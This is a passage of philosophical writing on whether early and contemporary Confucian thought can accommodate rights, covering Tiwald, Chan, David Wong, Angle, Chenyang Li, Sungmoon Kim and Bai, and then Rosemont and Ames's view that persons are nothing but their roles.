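To show what is missing without these features, Tiwald imagines a school where several pupils protest that their teacher, Ms Crab, sets too much trivial homework. The principal concludes that Ms Crab should encourage her pupils more, and never considers whether the homework wastes their time. When a bullied boy says that he fears for his life and asks to move to another school, the principal decides to mediate between him and the bullies instead. The principal takes complaints seriously as information about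 how his pupils feel, but he has no obligation to act on a claim just because a pupil makes it. If a pupil gets what she asked for, it is because he had already decided to provide it.

The principal may well be good at his job. If the boy left, the bullies might pick on someone else, and mediation might work. But the outcome depends on the principal's judgement. If he thinks the boy is exaggerating, or would rather the parents didn't hear about bullying, the boy can only repeat himself. If the boy had a right to be safe at school, the principal could still try mediation, but he would have to explain how it would keep the boy safe, and the boy could hold him to it.

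Tiwald thinks that the remedies in Confucius and Mencius resemble this school more than a system of rights. He finds little evidence about whether they thought litigants could claim things as their right. Even if they accepted such claims in legal practice, they may have seen them as a convenient way to keep the peace rather than as moral entitlements. Mencius approves of overthrowing tyrants, but on Tiwald's reading he never lets the common people judge when to do it. Much of this is an argument from silence, though, and books that mostly advise rulers and officials may contain little about what ordinary litigants thought they deserved.

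Tiwald's test is also stricter than the definition of a claim-right, which requires only that someone owe a duty to the holder. Parents can owe a baby food, although she cannot claim anything as her right. So the early Confucians could fail Tiwald's test and still believe that sons owe care to their fathers, or even that rulers owe it to widows. Their view would lack the part that mattered most to Feinberg, the widow's ability to insist on that care.

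Chan's fallback rights pass the test easily. A citizen who uses her right to a fair trial claims it for herself, and the court must respond because it is her right. If Tiwald has read Confucius and Mencius correctly, Chan has added something new to the tradition. Chan could accept this, since he says he wants to give Confucianism "a modern twist".

### Whether the right must exist before the breakdown

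Ihara accepts that outsiders must sometimes protect children from their families. But he thinks rights arise only once a family is in trouble, so children in healthy families don't already have them.

Suppose a husband who has always been gentle hits his wife, and the marriage never recovers. If she acquires a right against violence only when the marriage breaks down, the first blow did not violate it. She could demand that he never hit her again, but she would have no claim to an apology or compensation for the first blow. It is more natural to think that she had the right all along but no reason to invoke it. Ihara could answer that the husband violated the duties of his role, and that anyone may criticize him for it. But if he owed those duties to *her*, she had a claim-right before he hit her.

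Chan says that Confucians turn to rights only when relationships "break down completely". This is reasonable advice about ordinary quarrels, but it would be a dangerous rule for a court, because someone has to decide when a relationship has broken down. A husband may apologize, his parents may say that all couples quarrel, and his wife may still hope that he will change. If she has no rights until everyone agrees that the marriage has failed, anyone who wants her to stay can deny her those rights by insisting that nothing is wrong.

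People also have to prepare fallbacks before they need them. The grocer cannot recover a debt that he never wrote down, and a woman who leaves home at midnight depends on a police force, a court and a shelter that already exist. Ihara could accept this as a reason to have the institutions ready and still deny that anyone has a moral right before the need arises. But a wife who knows that the court must hear her if her husband ever hits her already has something she can count on, even if her marriage stays good and she never uses it.

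### Whether an unused right damages trust

Even an unused right may do some harm. Tiwald points out that Waldron's grocer must have his right in mind, since by Waldron's account he would not give credit without it. Early Confucians would object to this even if he never sued anyone, because they cared about people's reasons for being kind. Mencius looked back to a time when people went to market only to exchange what they had for what they lacked. Then a greedy man found a high spot from which he could see how to take all the profit, and officials began to tax the traders. Mencius regretted these changes, and Tiwald thinks he would also have seen the grocer's guarantee as a concession.

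However, something can make an act possible without being the reason for it. A woman who drives her neighbour to hospital would not do so if her car had no brakes, but the brakes are not why she helps. The grocer may give credit because he likes his customer, and be able to do so because he knows it won't ruin him. If he thinks about his legal position every time she buys a loaf of bread, the Confucian worry is more serious.

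It also matters whether anyone has to ask for the protection. A man who asks his fiancée to sign a prenuptial agreement reveals that he has doubts, but no one learns anything about him from a law that divides the property of every divorcing couple. If the law didn't protect grocers, Waldron's grocer might ask a new customer to leave her watch as security, which would make it harder for them to become friends.

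Rights can also make generosity possible. Tiwald borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Meyer, in which a man named Bert reaches the last free washing machine in a laundromat just before a neighbour who needs it more. Bert lets the neighbour go first, which is admirable partly because he was entitled to keep the machine.

Tiwald considers whether xiao might depend on rights in the same way, since children seem to owe their parents special gratitude for giving more than they had to. He finds it more likely that early Confucians saw parents and rulers as having discretion. Nobody could force them to be generous, though they still ought to be. But this discretion belongs mainly to the people in charge, whereas Bert's neighbour would have had the same right as Bert if he had arrived first. Children can also be grateful to parents who owe them something. A daughter can think her parents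 owed her food and an education, and still be grateful for the nights they sat up with her and the holidays they gave up.

Having rights to fall back on can still do some damage to family relationships. A son who expects his sisters to sue him over their mother's estate might keep the receipt for every meal he cooks her. She would eat just as well, but the meals would not mean quite the same thing. Tiwald and Waldron argue from examples, not from evidence about how often people behave this way. How often they do probably depends less on whether the right exists than on how often they see other families end up in court.

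### Tiwald's middle ground

Tiwald does not think it altogether bad that Confucius and Mencius lacked rights in the full sense, because each of the three features he identifies leaves room for compromise. For example, people could speak up first for the rights of their close friends and relatives instead of their own. If Jun pointed out that Lan always ends up doing the nursing, she would avoid looking selfish and would know that he had noticed. But this works only if somebody notices, and a wife whose relatives all take her husband's side still has to be able to speak for herself.

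Tiwald also suggests that Confucians could let a person's basic rights sometimes override the interests of her family or community, while expecting her to appeal to a wider good as well whenever she can. Most defenders of rights think it is enough to claim the right. The bullied boy could add that frightened pupils learn very little and that tolerating bullying makes a school worse for everyone. This may persuade the principal when talk of rights would only annoy him. But appealing to the wider good should remain a courtesy. If the boy had to prove that protecting him was best for the school, he could lose his protection when the bullies' parents offered to pay for a new gym.

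## Arguments for rights from Confucian premises

Some Confucians think that a good society needs rights even when its relationships are going well. They usually argue that rights promote things Confucians already value, such as honest government, virtue or education. If the argument appeals to the good of the community, the right may be as insecure as the bullied boy's would have been.

### Dissent and the common good

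David Wong distinguishes two ways to defend a right, as Shun and Wong explain in their introduction. On *autonomy grounds*, a right limits how far others may sacrifice a person's interests for the public good. On *communal grounds*, a community needs the right in order to promote its common good. Suppose a town council wants to silence a pharmacist who keeps complaining about the water. Autonomy grounds would protect her speech even if the town would be better off without her complaints, while communal grounds would protect it because the town needs to hear about its water.

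Wong finds the beginnings of a communal argument for free speech in the early Confucians. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy*, he develops it roughly as follows:

1. Mencius advises kings to give the people's opinion more weight than their ministers' in certain crucial decisions. Xunzi says that subordinates need to speak freely to their superiors.
2. People cannot speak freely if they fear that their superiors will suppress them.
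3. Anyone who wants honest advice therefore has reason to protect the people who give it.
4. Those people have a justifiable claim to protection, which is a right in a "thin" sense.

A "thick" right, by contrast, would hold independently of any view about what makes a human life good, and Wong thinks it plausible that Confucians have no such notion. But a thin right can still belong to the pharmacist. In many countries, for example, journalists may refuse to name their sources because the public benefits, but the journalist invokes the right, and a court that ignored it would wrong the journalist.

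The pharmacist may also be mistaken about the water. Suppose the residents of a city raise a hundred objections to its plans each year. Ten are sound, and each saves the city $1 million. The other ninety are mistaken, and each wastes $20,000. If everyone may speak, the city gains $8.2 million. A censor who blocks 81 of the mistaken objections, but also three of the sound ones, reduces the gain to about $6.8 million, so the city does better to protect its mistaken critics as well. But if he blocked the same 81 and only one sound objection, the city would gain about $8.8 million, more than it gains when everyone may speak.

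Wong's argument therefore depends on censors being fairly poor judges of which criticism to suppress. They usually are, especially when the criticism concerns themselves or their employers, but a right justified this way weakens as their judgment improves.

Some speech does not benefit the community. For example, a widower might write bleak poems that upset his neighbours and teach them nothing. If the town bans the poems, those who justify free speech by personal autonomy can say that the town has wronged him, but those who justify it by its benefit to the community can say only that towns that ban poems tend to ban useful speech later. A narrow enough ban might avoid that.

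Wong grants that one can argue that a system of responsibilities protects individuals less than a system of rights does when their interests seriously threaten the community's. He suggests that belonging to a community and respect for the individual are both real goods, and that a tradition may reasonably put either first. This is a fair view of the two traditions, but it is less satisfying for the widower, who did not choose which one he would live under.

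At a conference that Hong Kong Baptist University (2024) held on human rights, Baldwin Wong defended a stronger right to free speech. He reports that several Confucians, including Joseph Chan, would let the state restrict things like pornography and hate speech to help people become virtuous. In reply, he draws on the moral psychology of the Ming dynasty Confucian Wang Yangming. On his reading, Wang thought that people should improve themselves instead of trying to change others' beliefs by words or force, and that others would gradually follow. Baldwin Wong concludes that the state should restrict speech only for publicly justifiable reasons such as preventing violence, and not because the speech is immoral or disturbs harmony.

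This would protect the widower, but it relies on a psychological claim. If censorship did sometimes make people better, Wang's theory would no longer give Confucians a reason to oppose it.

A right to speak is also of little use to people whom nobody believes. Some philosophers worry that AI systems can damage a person's credibility, for example if software marks the pharmacist's complaints as unreliable before any official reads them. In *Epistemic Rights as Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wong Pak Hang asks which rights against such harms a Confucian account of knowledge could support.

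### Laws for virtuous people

Stephen Angle connects rights more closely with virtue. In *Rethinking Confucian Sovereignty*, he argues that Confucian commitments require democracy and are not merely compatible with it. He starts from a tension in Mencius, who thinks everyone can become good but treats the common people as a mass with fixed needs. Mencius sometimes compares the ruler to a parent, and Angle points out that a parent should treat each child as distinct.

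Angle builds on Mou Zongsan, a twentieth-century Confucian who taught in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Mou thought that people must restrict how they act on their moral insight by accepting laws that do not depend on it. Otherwise, a ruler who believes he is wise can override everyone else in the name of virtue.

A judge's work shows why virtue might have to limit itself. Suppose a perceptive judge can tell who is guilty nineteen times out of twenty without hearing the evidence. If he convicts 200 people a year this way, he sends ten innocent people to prison. Those ten cases feel the same to him as the other 190, so he cannot correct his mistakes by trying harder to be good. If he cares about the people in front of him, he will want a rule that gives each of them a hearing, even when he feels certain.

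This is a good Confucian argument for a right to a fair trial, and it gives rights a permanent place, because even excellent people make mistakes they cannot detect. It also helps answer the objection that, if rights exist to help people become virtuous, the state might withdraw them from anyone who misuses them. Angle can reply that some official would then have to decide who is misusing them, and that the law is supposed to restrain this kind of judgement.

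Angle's case for a right to take part in politics is more debatable. At the Hong Kong conference he examined how far Confucian citizenship requires active participation, a requirement that would give citizens a right to participate. People who never share responsibility for anything beyond their families may well fail to develop some virtues. But a beekeeper who has never voted can be generous, honest and brave, and Confucius spent most of his life out of office. Angle needs the more limited claim that taking part in public life is an important part of full virtue. On that view, a state that excludes the beekeeper from public life denies him something valuable, even if he is already more virtuous than most voters.

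### Schools and workplaces

Chenyang Li argues that all people have a right to education because education is what makes us human. Li cites passages in which Confucius wants to teach without class distinctions and Xunzi says that to pursue learning is to be human and to give it up is to be a beast. Xunzi also observes that the children of four different peoples cry with the same sound at birth but grow up with different customs because of their education.

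Chan thinks that governments can provide for social needs through ordinary policy, without a human right. Li replies that a policy lasts only as long as the government's goodwill. He compares public schools, which many American state constitutions protect, with public universities, which lack the same protection. Between 2008 and 2013, Arizona cut its support for higher education by nearly 37 per cent and New Hampshire by 36 per cent. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators had another reason to cut universities first. Universities can charge students more when they lose public money, which public schools generally cannot do.

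Li also considers parents who want their child to earn money instead of going to school. The state or a court-appointed guardian could then enforce the child's right to schooling. Li calls this right a fallback, but the child holds it against her parents before anything goes wrong, while the family may still be affectionate and united.

Li's argument that people have a right to education because education makes them human needs more work. It might seem to give a weaker claim to a child with a severe cognitive disability, who may never learn to read. Li would presumably reject this, but he would have to add something to the argument, perhaps that a little learning can matter as much to her as a great deal does to others.

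Li also ranks education above other civil and political rights. A government could use this ranking to justify postponing elections until its citizens are ready. Li's view that the members of each society should decide by rational deliberation what schools teach counts against such a delay, because people cannot deliberate unless they are already free to speak and meet.

More recently, Li has argued that harmony itself requires human rights today, because harmony needs social rules and appropriate modern rules include rights. Benedict Chan and Baldwin Wong's 2026 collection, *Human Rights and East Asian Philosophy*, includes an essay on this theme.

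Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist, makes a similar case about work. In a 2014 article on Confucian ethics and labour rights, he considers workplaces where not everyone is virtuous. He argues that people who take part in the rites of such a workplace still have a Confucian reason to value rights there, so managers should balance rites and rights.

A small factory illustrates what personal relationships and legal rights each contribute. The manager greets his workers by name, attends their parents' funerals and eats with them at New Year. His care makes the factory a better place to work, and no law could produce it. But when an order is late, he asks a machinist to work a third night shift in a row. Because he came to her father's funeral, she finds it hard to refuse. A legal limit on hours lets her go home without seeming ungrateful and protects the manager from asking for too much.

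Rights can be useful even where people treat each other well, since affection itself can put pressure on a worker. Kim's appeal to "balance" is the weak point, because if the manager decides how much weight the worker's right has against the factory's customs, she is again relying on his goodwill. The argument works best if managers balance rites and rights when they design the workplace, and then keep to the limit on hours even when an order is late.

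### Equal dignity and the vote

Sungmoon Kim argues from respect for persons. In the article *Confucianism, Moral Equality, and Human Rights*, Kim (2015) contends that Mencius acknowledged core human rights, civil and political as well as socioeconomic, because he believed in universal moral equality and human dignity. Mencius does say that everyone has something honourable within himself. He contrasts it with the honours given by the powerful nobleman Zhao Meng, who could also take them away.

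At the Hong Kong conference, Sungmoon Kim applied this idea to a dispute among living Confucians. Confucian meritocrats want the wise and virtuous to have more political power, while Confucian democrats want citizens to share it equally. He traces the disagreement to two ideas of dignity. In the first, people *achieve* dignity by becoming virtuous, so some have more of it than others. In the second, people have dignity because of their *potential* for virtue, which everyone shares equally.

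He admits that the meritocrats have strong support in the classics, especially in Xunzi. But nearly all meritocrats also accept that the law should protect everyone's rights equally, and he argues that unequal dignity cannot justify equal protection. If a sage has more dignity than a pickpocket, it is hard to see why a court should treat assaults on them alike. He concludes that Confucians should base dignity on potential, and that this supports two fundamental rights, one to participate equally in politics and the other to equal protection of constitutional rights.

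The argument seriously challenges meritocrats, but they can answer it by basing legal protection on potential and political office on achievement. Hospitals similarly treat every patient with equal care but let only trained surgeons operate, even if everyone has the potential to become a surgeon.

Sungmoon Kim's argument from equal dignity to an equal vote needs a reason why politics differs from surgery. One is that patients can usually refuse an operation, while citizens have to obey laws they voted against. Another is Angle's claim that people need to take part in politics to develop their potential fully. Either reason would make the argument much stronger, but it would then rest on more than dignity.

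### Mencius on removing tyrants

Defenders of Confucian rights often cite two conversations about bad rulers between Mencius and King Xuan of Qi. In one, Mencius asked what the king would do with a marshal who could not manage his soldiers, and the king said he would dismiss him. When Mencius then asked what should happen if someone could not govern the country, the king "turned to his advisors and spoke of other matters". In the other, the king asked whether a vassal may kill his ruler. Mencius answered that a ruler who destroys humaneness and rightness is merely a "fellow", and that he had heard of the execution of the fellow Zhou, an infamous tyrant, but not of the killing of a true king.

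David Wong writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Mencius thereby recognized a right to revolution. Justin Tiwald disagrees in *A Right of Rebellion in the Mengzi?* (2008), arguing that these passages show that someone may remove a tyrant, but not that the people may. He holds that the people have a right of rebellion only if their own judgements about when and how to rebel help make the rebellion legitimate.

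Part of Tiwald's evidence is what Mencius said about an attack on the state of Yan. When an adviser from Qi asked whether it was all right to attack Yan, Mencius said yes. After Qi attacked, Mencius explained that if the adviser had asked *who* might attack, he would have answered that only "Heaven's Delegated Official" could. Mencius compared this to the execution of a murderer, which may be right even though only the marshal may carry it out.

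The people's responses help to identify this official. Mencius says that Heaven does not speak but shows its choice through how the people respond to a ruler, such as by praising him in songs or moving to his state. The people must be as devoted to a rebel leader as children are to their parents. Tiwald argues that these responses show how well people are living, not whether they think a revolt is legitimate. The people can only have come to love the leader's rule if he has already governed some territory, so even a perfectly virtuous commoner could not qualify.

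A shepherd can learn from his flock which pasture is better without letting it decide where to go. Mencius uses a similar image when he tells an official that a man who agrees to look after someone else's cattle must find them grass or return them to their owner. The herdsman owes this care to the owner, not to the cattle. If the image extends to kings, they may owe good government to Heaven and not to the people, much as husbands in Feinberg's imaginary Nowheresville owe fidelity to God.

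The same doubt applies to Wang (2026), who argues that Mencius and John Locke both derived ideas of natural rights from religious theories of human nature and political duty. Wang stresses that Mencius gave rulers duties to their subjects. A duty with a divine origin can be owed to human beings, but we would need more from Mencius to tell whether subjects, or only Heaven, may hold a ruler to it.

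Tiwald sees advantages in Mencius's view. People usually know whether they are safe and well fed, and a government can't deceive them about this as easily as about its courage or moral conviction. However, if no reforming prince exists, or none comes, the people may only withhold their love and refuse to die for their ruler. On Tiwald's reading, Mencius does not let them overthrow him.

Tao (2026), in *Shuwu's Tragedy*, finds strong support for Tiwald's reading in later Confucian commentaries on a case from 632 BCE. Shuwu, a prince of the state of Wey, governed while his elder brother, the duke, was in flight, and settled a conflict with the stronger state of Jin. He planned to return the throne, but the duke murdered him. A minister named Yuan Xuan escaped and accused the duke before the ruler of Jin, which led to more killings at Wey's court. The commentators debated whether a minister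 could denounce his own ruler for brutality. Their commentaries are better evidence of how later Confucians thought about tyranny than of what Mencius meant. And because Yuan Xuan was a minister, the case is not direct evidence about what commoners may do.

Rulers could find the *Mencius* threatening even without a popular right of rebellion in it. In the fourteenth century, the first Ming emperor had offending passages removed.

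### Liberal strands and the Universal Declaration

Wm. Theodore de Bary, an American historian of Chinese thought, looked for liberal strands in later Confucianism as well as in the classics. He emphasized the Neo-Confucian ideal of "getting it oneself", which requires each student to find the truth personally. He also emphasized the voluntary compacts in which villagers agreed to help and correct one another. He translated Huang Zongxi, who in 1663 attacked rulers for treating the empire as their private property. Huang wanted the emperor to visit the Imperial College every month, sit among the students and listen while the head of the college criticized his government.

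This is much closer to an institution for dissent than anything in Mencius. But Huang gave the power to criticize mainly to scholars, and in the same chapter he proposed burning the printing blocks of novels and popular songs. He protected speech that he thought useful to the public and would have destroyed much of the rest. The widower faces the same risk if his rights rest on communal grounds.

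In *Human Rights in Chinese Thought* (2002), Angle traces Chinese discussion of rights back to Confucians of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, though he does not claim that they had the modern concept. According to *The Individual and the Communal* (2026), he and Marina Svensson hold that Chinese had no word for "rights" before the mid-nineteenth century, and that earlier writers on "privileges and powers" lacked the idea of a right that protects an individual against the general interest.

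A tradition can also come to defend rights late in its history. Law & Liberty's *The Promise of Confucian Liberty* compares Confucianism with the European natural law tradition, whose followers likewise held that people belong by nature to families and political communities, and eventually came to defend natural rights. Reformers of the late Qing dynasty such as Yan Fu saw liberal institutions as a way to fulfil Confucian ideals, including universal education and impartial justice. A companion essay, Law & Liberty's *Vindicating Confucian Liberty*, concedes that no classical Confucian developed a theory under which the people could revoke their government. The comparison shows that Confucians could come to defend natural rights too, but not that their principles require it.

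Peng-chun Chang, a philosopher and diplomat, is the best example of someone who argued for rights from Confucian premises. He was vice-chairman of the UN commission that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He suggested that its first article should mention ren as well as reason, and explained the Chinese character as something like "two-man-mindedness". The drafters chose the word "conscience", which loses most of the meaning of ren. Chang also argued against basing the article on God or nature, so that people with different beliefs could accept it.

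Shaun O'Dwyer, another speaker at Hong Kong Baptist University, cites Chang's role in reply to Confucians who think human rights assume a Western picture of autonomous individuals. Chang's role makes it harder to describe the Declaration as a purely Western document. But he had studied at Columbia University, and one diplomat's involvement cannot show that Confucianism and human rights are consistent. O'Dwyer also thinks Chang's example is not enough. Many East Asian human rights activists associate Confucianism with the region's post-war dictatorships, while churches won respect there by opposing them.

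### Moral inequality

Robert Weatherley, who studies Chinese politics, denies that traditional Confucianism had any room for rights. He argues that human rights are based on moral equality, while Confucians judged people by their positions in the family and society. They valued harmony above all and believed that it required a hierarchy. Each person had so many duties that almost nobody could pursue separate interests, so the idea of a right never developed.

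As history, much of this is persuasive. A wife who had to obey her husband, and a son who had to obey his father, could hardly have regarded themselves as holding the same rights. Levi Checketts gives a modern example. The Japanese army forced an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 Korean girls and women into sexual slavery, and Checketts attributes the survivors' silence until the early 1990s largely to the oppressive atmosphere of Korean Confucian culture. (Shame silences victims of sexual violence in many other cultures too, so it is hard to know how much of this to blame on Confucianism.)

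Weatherley's argument works better against equal human rights than against rights in general. People of unequal rank can have claims on each other, as a medieval tenant could have a claim to his land against his lord. Confucians also disagreed with one another, and Mencius's belief that everyone can become good gives modern Confucians a reason to reject the hierarchy that Weatherley describes. Weatherley may be right that most Confucians believed in this hierarchy, but Sungmoon Kim is right about the conclusion they should have drawn.

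Some contemporary Confucians accept rights but keep them subordinate. According to *Political Confucianism and Human Rights* (Corrigan 2022), the Chinese philosopher Tongdong Bai proposes three ways for Confucians to endorse rights. They can talk about duties instead of rights, use rights as a fallback, or justify rights by a higher good such as harmony or benevolent paternalism. Bai accepts rights to food, education, health care, free speech and freedom from torture, but wants to limit the principle of one person, one vote.

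When Bai translates rights into duties, he emphasizes the giver's enforceable obligation rather than the receiver's entitlement to demand what is owed. This leaves out what mattered most to Feinberg, which here is a hungry man's ability to insist on his own meal.

Bai would not let neo-Nazis march through a community of Holocaust survivors, a limit on speech that many liberals would accept. But he would also deny people who hold no office an unlimited freedom to criticize those who do. He could cite *Analects* 8.14, where Confucius says that people who do not hold an office should not plan its policies. Yet the pharmacist holds no office, and her complaints about the water are the kind of speech that David Wong thinks a community most needs. Confucians who accept communal grounds for rights therefore have a reason from within their own tradition to reject Bai's limit on criticizing officeholders.

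The authors differ in why people should have rights, which rights they should have, and who holds them:

| Author | Ground | Scope | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Wong | The community needs honest criticism and peaceful ways to settle disagreements | Mainly speech and dissent | Members of the community who speak up |
| Stephen Angle | Full virtue needs public life, and laws that no one's virtue can override | Legal protection and political participation | Every citizen |
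| Chenyang Li | Education makes people human | Education, with primacy over civil and political rights | Everyone |
| Tae Wan Kim | Real workplaces fall short of Confucian ideals | Labour rights alongside workplace rites | Workers |
| Sungmoon Kim | Equal potential for virtue gives people equal dignity | Civil, political and socioeconomic rights | Everyone, with political rights for citizens |
| Tongdong Bai | Duties and higher Confucian goods | Basic needs, humane treatment and limited free speech | Unclear, since he stresses the giver's duty |
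| Robert Weatherley | None in traditional Confucianism, because it ranks people morally | None | No one |

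## Whether persons are only their roles, and whether that would rule out rights

Rosemont and Ames object to rights largely on the ground that the individual who was supposed to hold them does not exist. Their argument depends on two separate claims, and one could accept either and reject the other. The first is that persons are only their roles, and the second is that such persons cannot hold rights, or at least have no use for them. Someone who defends free speech because the community needs criticism can leave open whether a person is more than her roles.

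### Cause, part or whole

Ruth has worked as a night nurse for thirty years, and she is also a mother, a sister and a neighbour. If we say that her roles "constitute" her, we could mean any of three things:

- **Cause.** Her roles have made her who she is. Nursing, for example, has left her patient and hard to shock.
- **Part.** Her roles belong to who she is, along with other things such as her memories, her temper and her body. When she retires, she will lose something of herself as well as a job.
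- **Whole.** Ruth is a nurse, mother, sister, neighbour and so on, and there is nothing else for her to be.

Hardly anyone denies that roles shape people. Ames and Rosemont's view is distinctive because they think roles are the whole of a person, but Rosemont's wording varies. In the 1991 essay that Rosemont and Ames reprint, he says that other people determine "much of who and what I am", which is a claim about causes. He also calls himself "first, foremost, and most basically a son", which allows that he may be other things less basically. He is stricter in *Against Individualism*, which Connolly quotes in *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics*. There he says that once we have specified all of someone's roles, there is "nothing left over" from which to build an autonomous self.

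Rosemont's examples mostly support the weaker readings. He points out that our tone of voice changes when we turn from a parent to a friend. This shows that roles affect how we behave, but the voice is still recognisably the same person's.

*Who's Which?*, a blog post on the 1991 essay, further objects that Rosemont sets out to explain what a person is, but then has the ghost of Confucius tell him *which* person he is, the son of Henry and Sally. Calling an apple "the one on the left" may identify it, but does not explain what an apple is. We could pick out everyone by their family ties even if each of us were an immortal soul.

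The post also suggests a reply for Rosemont. Nobody would mind if someone secretly swapped similar apples, but it matters a great deal whose son a man is. This is a good reason to think relationships are important to persons, though not that a person consists only of relationships.

### Promises and debts

A man promises his wife that if she dies first, he will keep supporting her disabled brother. She dies. Rosemont says that becoming a widower literally makes a man a different person, so the man could apparently tell his brother-in-law that someone else made the promise.

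Nobody would accept this excuse, and a joke in *Who's Which?* shows what is wrong with it. A waiter brings one customer's sandwich to another man, and the customer tells him to bring the man a different one. The waiter takes a bite out of the sandwich and says, "Now it's different." It has changed, but it is still the same sandwich. The post also mentions a student who appealed after Harvard revoked his admission. He apologised for his past behaviour and wrote that he was no longer the same person. If he had meant this literally, he would have had nothing to apologise for.

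Rosemont could reply that the widower's role has not ended, and that he is still living as a husband when he looks after his wife's brother. Mary Bockover, who was Rosemont's student, describes her own loss in this way in *Self and Social Roles as Chimeras* (2018). She writes that she became a different person when Rosemont died, but did not lose the part of her that exists because of him.

Divorce is harder for Rosemont to explain. Suppose a man borrows $10,000 from his father-in-law and his marriage then breaks up. He is no longer anyone's son-in-law, yet he still owes the money. If he is only his roles, Rosemont has to explain why he still owes the debt after those roles have changed.

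The man's debt to his father-in-law might survive the divorce because his body does. In an example philosophers often use, squashing a clay statue destroys the statue but not the clay. One living human being could similarly make up a married person and later a divorced one. But then the human being seems to owe the money, and he looks rather like the self beneath the roles that Ames denies.

A better answer is that a person consists of all the roles in a whole life. The married man and the divorced man are then two stages of one person, so he still owes the debt. Rosemont would have to stop saying that divorce makes him a different person, but this answer suits the *Analects*, where Confucius describes himself at fifteen, thirty and seventy as one man who kept learning. However, if the man is this particular life of roles, he could not have stayed single, because the person living that single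 life in his body would have been someone else.

### Deciding whether to become a parent

This consequence matters to a woman who is deciding whether to have a child and wants to know which future would be better for her. If persons are whole lives of roles, the mother and the childless woman are two different people. The view therefore implies, strangely, that she is settling which of them she has been all along rather than comparing two futures of her own.

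Role ethicists can usefully point out that becoming a mother will change what she wants, so her present wishes are an uncertain guide. Her roles also give her reasons to have a child, since her husband hopes for one and her mother would love a grandchild. But she has to weigh these reasons against her doubts, and she can't learn from being a wife and a daughter how much weight to give them. Being a mother can't guide her either, because she isn't one yet. Bockover says that building a self partly involves how we want others to identify us, and this seems true of her decision.

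### Twins and lost memories

Ames and Rosemont can tell apart two women who are both daughters, nurses and mothers, because each is related to different people. Newborn twins are harder to tell apart this way, because they have the same parents and grandparents. Their family relations differ only in that Anna has Beth for a sister and Beth has Anna. This is a difference only if there are already two girls, and there are two because they have separate bodies. Ames agrees that persons are embodied, so he can accept this, but then the twins are two people before their roles distinguish them.

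The role account is strongest in the case of a woman whose illness has destroyed her memory and who no longer recognises her husband or her son. John Locke held that a person remains the same by being conscious of her past, which makes it hard to explain why the son should still regard her as the mother who raised him. Ames and Rosemont can explain this because, on their account, he is still her son and can keep the relationship going for both of them by playing her the songs she used to sing.

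Still, the woman is frightened and wants someone to hold her hand. She would feel this way even if her family never found her, and the fear is not one of her roles. Bockover thinks being a person also involves this kind of awareness, which she calls "embodied consciousness". It is how each of us experiences other people in the first place.

### The onion

Rosemont compares a person to an onion in reply to people who look for a self beneath the roles. Barry Allen's review (2015) of *Against Individualism* says we are our roles "as the onion is its leaves", with no essential core. According to Tong's *A Toolbox Perspective on Chinese-Self*, Rosemont contrasts this with a Western self that is like a peach, with a stone in the middle.

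The comparison shows that a thing can hold together without a core, which answers one objection well. But as Bockover notes, David Hume and the Buddhists also denied a permanent self, and they did not conclude that people are their roles. Hume found only a stream of perceptions. Ames and Rosemont therefore have to show that the layers are roles rather than experiences or habits. They say that recent neuroscience and social psychology support their doubts about the autonomous self, but that evidence has the same limit, because finding no single commander in the brain would support Hume's view as much as theirs.

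The onion is also a poor image for Ames and Rosemont's claim that we cannot describe a person apart from other people. An onion is still an onion when no others are nearby. It has no stone to stand for a core self, but it is as independent as a peach.

The political theorist Daniel Bell accepts much of Rosemont's view but thinks he goes too far. According to the reader's notes in *书评:Against Individualism* (2023), Bell asks in his review of Rosemont's book whether all our roles matter equally to our identity. Ruth is both a mother and a customer at the corner shop, but if she starts shopping elsewhere, she is surely still Ruth. Ames had answered a similar objection from Bell in 2012 by saying that all our roles make us who we are to some degree, but that we invest more in some than in others. This answer is sensible, but it raises the question of whether there is a self apart from the roles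 that does the investing.

Role ethicists could instead count only close and lasting roles, such as parent, spouse and friend. This resolves the corner shop example but not that of the divorced man, who has lost one of these roles.

Tong thinks that if a person is nothing but roles, a conflict between the inner layers becomes a self-contradiction. He mentions the forty-seven samurai, who resolved conflicting loyalties by killing themselves. His claim is too strong. If Ruth's son and her patient both need her at six o'clock, she has a problem, but she does not contradict herself. She still has to decide whom to help, though, and it is unclear how she could if she were only those two roles.

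### Whether roles need someone to stand in them

Roles also seem to require abilities that are not themselves roles. In *Who's Which?*, a man accidentally blows up his parents' mortal enemy while helping her pack explosives. He has done his parents a favour, but this doesn't make him a good son. He also isn't a good son if he is respectful only because someone is pointing a gun at him. To live a role well, he has to be responsible for what he does.

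Bockover agrees that people need the capacity to think autonomously as well as to live their roles. She gives Rosemont some credit, because these capacities alone do not make anyone a particular person. Ruth became a particular person by using them with her son, her patients and everyone else.

Chess is a better model for Ames and Rosemont than the onion. A bishop is a bishop only because of how it moves in relation to the other pieces, and players who have lost one can use a bottle cap without affecting the game. The piece is easy to replace because only its role matters. Ames and Rosemont, however, reject collectivism because nobody can replace a particular father. His history with his daughter may be what makes him irreplaceable, but that history requires someone who lived through it.

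Another of Bockover's objections is less convincing. Rosemont calls the autonomous self a chimera, yet he treats roles as real. She replies that roles are also constructed, since ideas of family and gender vary between times and places. But constructed things can be real, as money is, so roles could be human inventions and still be what we consist of.

The *Analects* itself offers some evidence that a person is more than their roles. Connolly cites a passage, which others have used for the same purpose, in which Confucius suggests that an exemplary person who went to live among the Yi tribes would change them without being changed himself. Such a person would leave nearly everyone he knows but keep his character. Ames could reply that he would have new roles among the Yi, but if he is already good when he arrives, his goodness does not come from those roles.

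The cases therefore suggest that our roles are part of who we are, but not all of it.

### From persons to rights

Suppose Ames and Rosemont are right anyway, and Ruth is only her roles. To conclude that she has no rights, they need a further premise:

1. Persons are nothing but their roles.
2. Only someone who exists apart from her roles can hold a right.
3. Therefore, nobody holds rights.

The second step is a claim about rights, which an account of persons cannot establish alone. It is also false of claim-rights that come with a role, such as a tenant's claim to proper notice before eviction. *Authentic Role Play*, an essay on social roles and selfhood, cites the anthropologist Ralph Linton's 1936 definition of a social status as a "system of rights and duties". If Ruth is her roles, and her roles include rights, then those rights are part of what she is.

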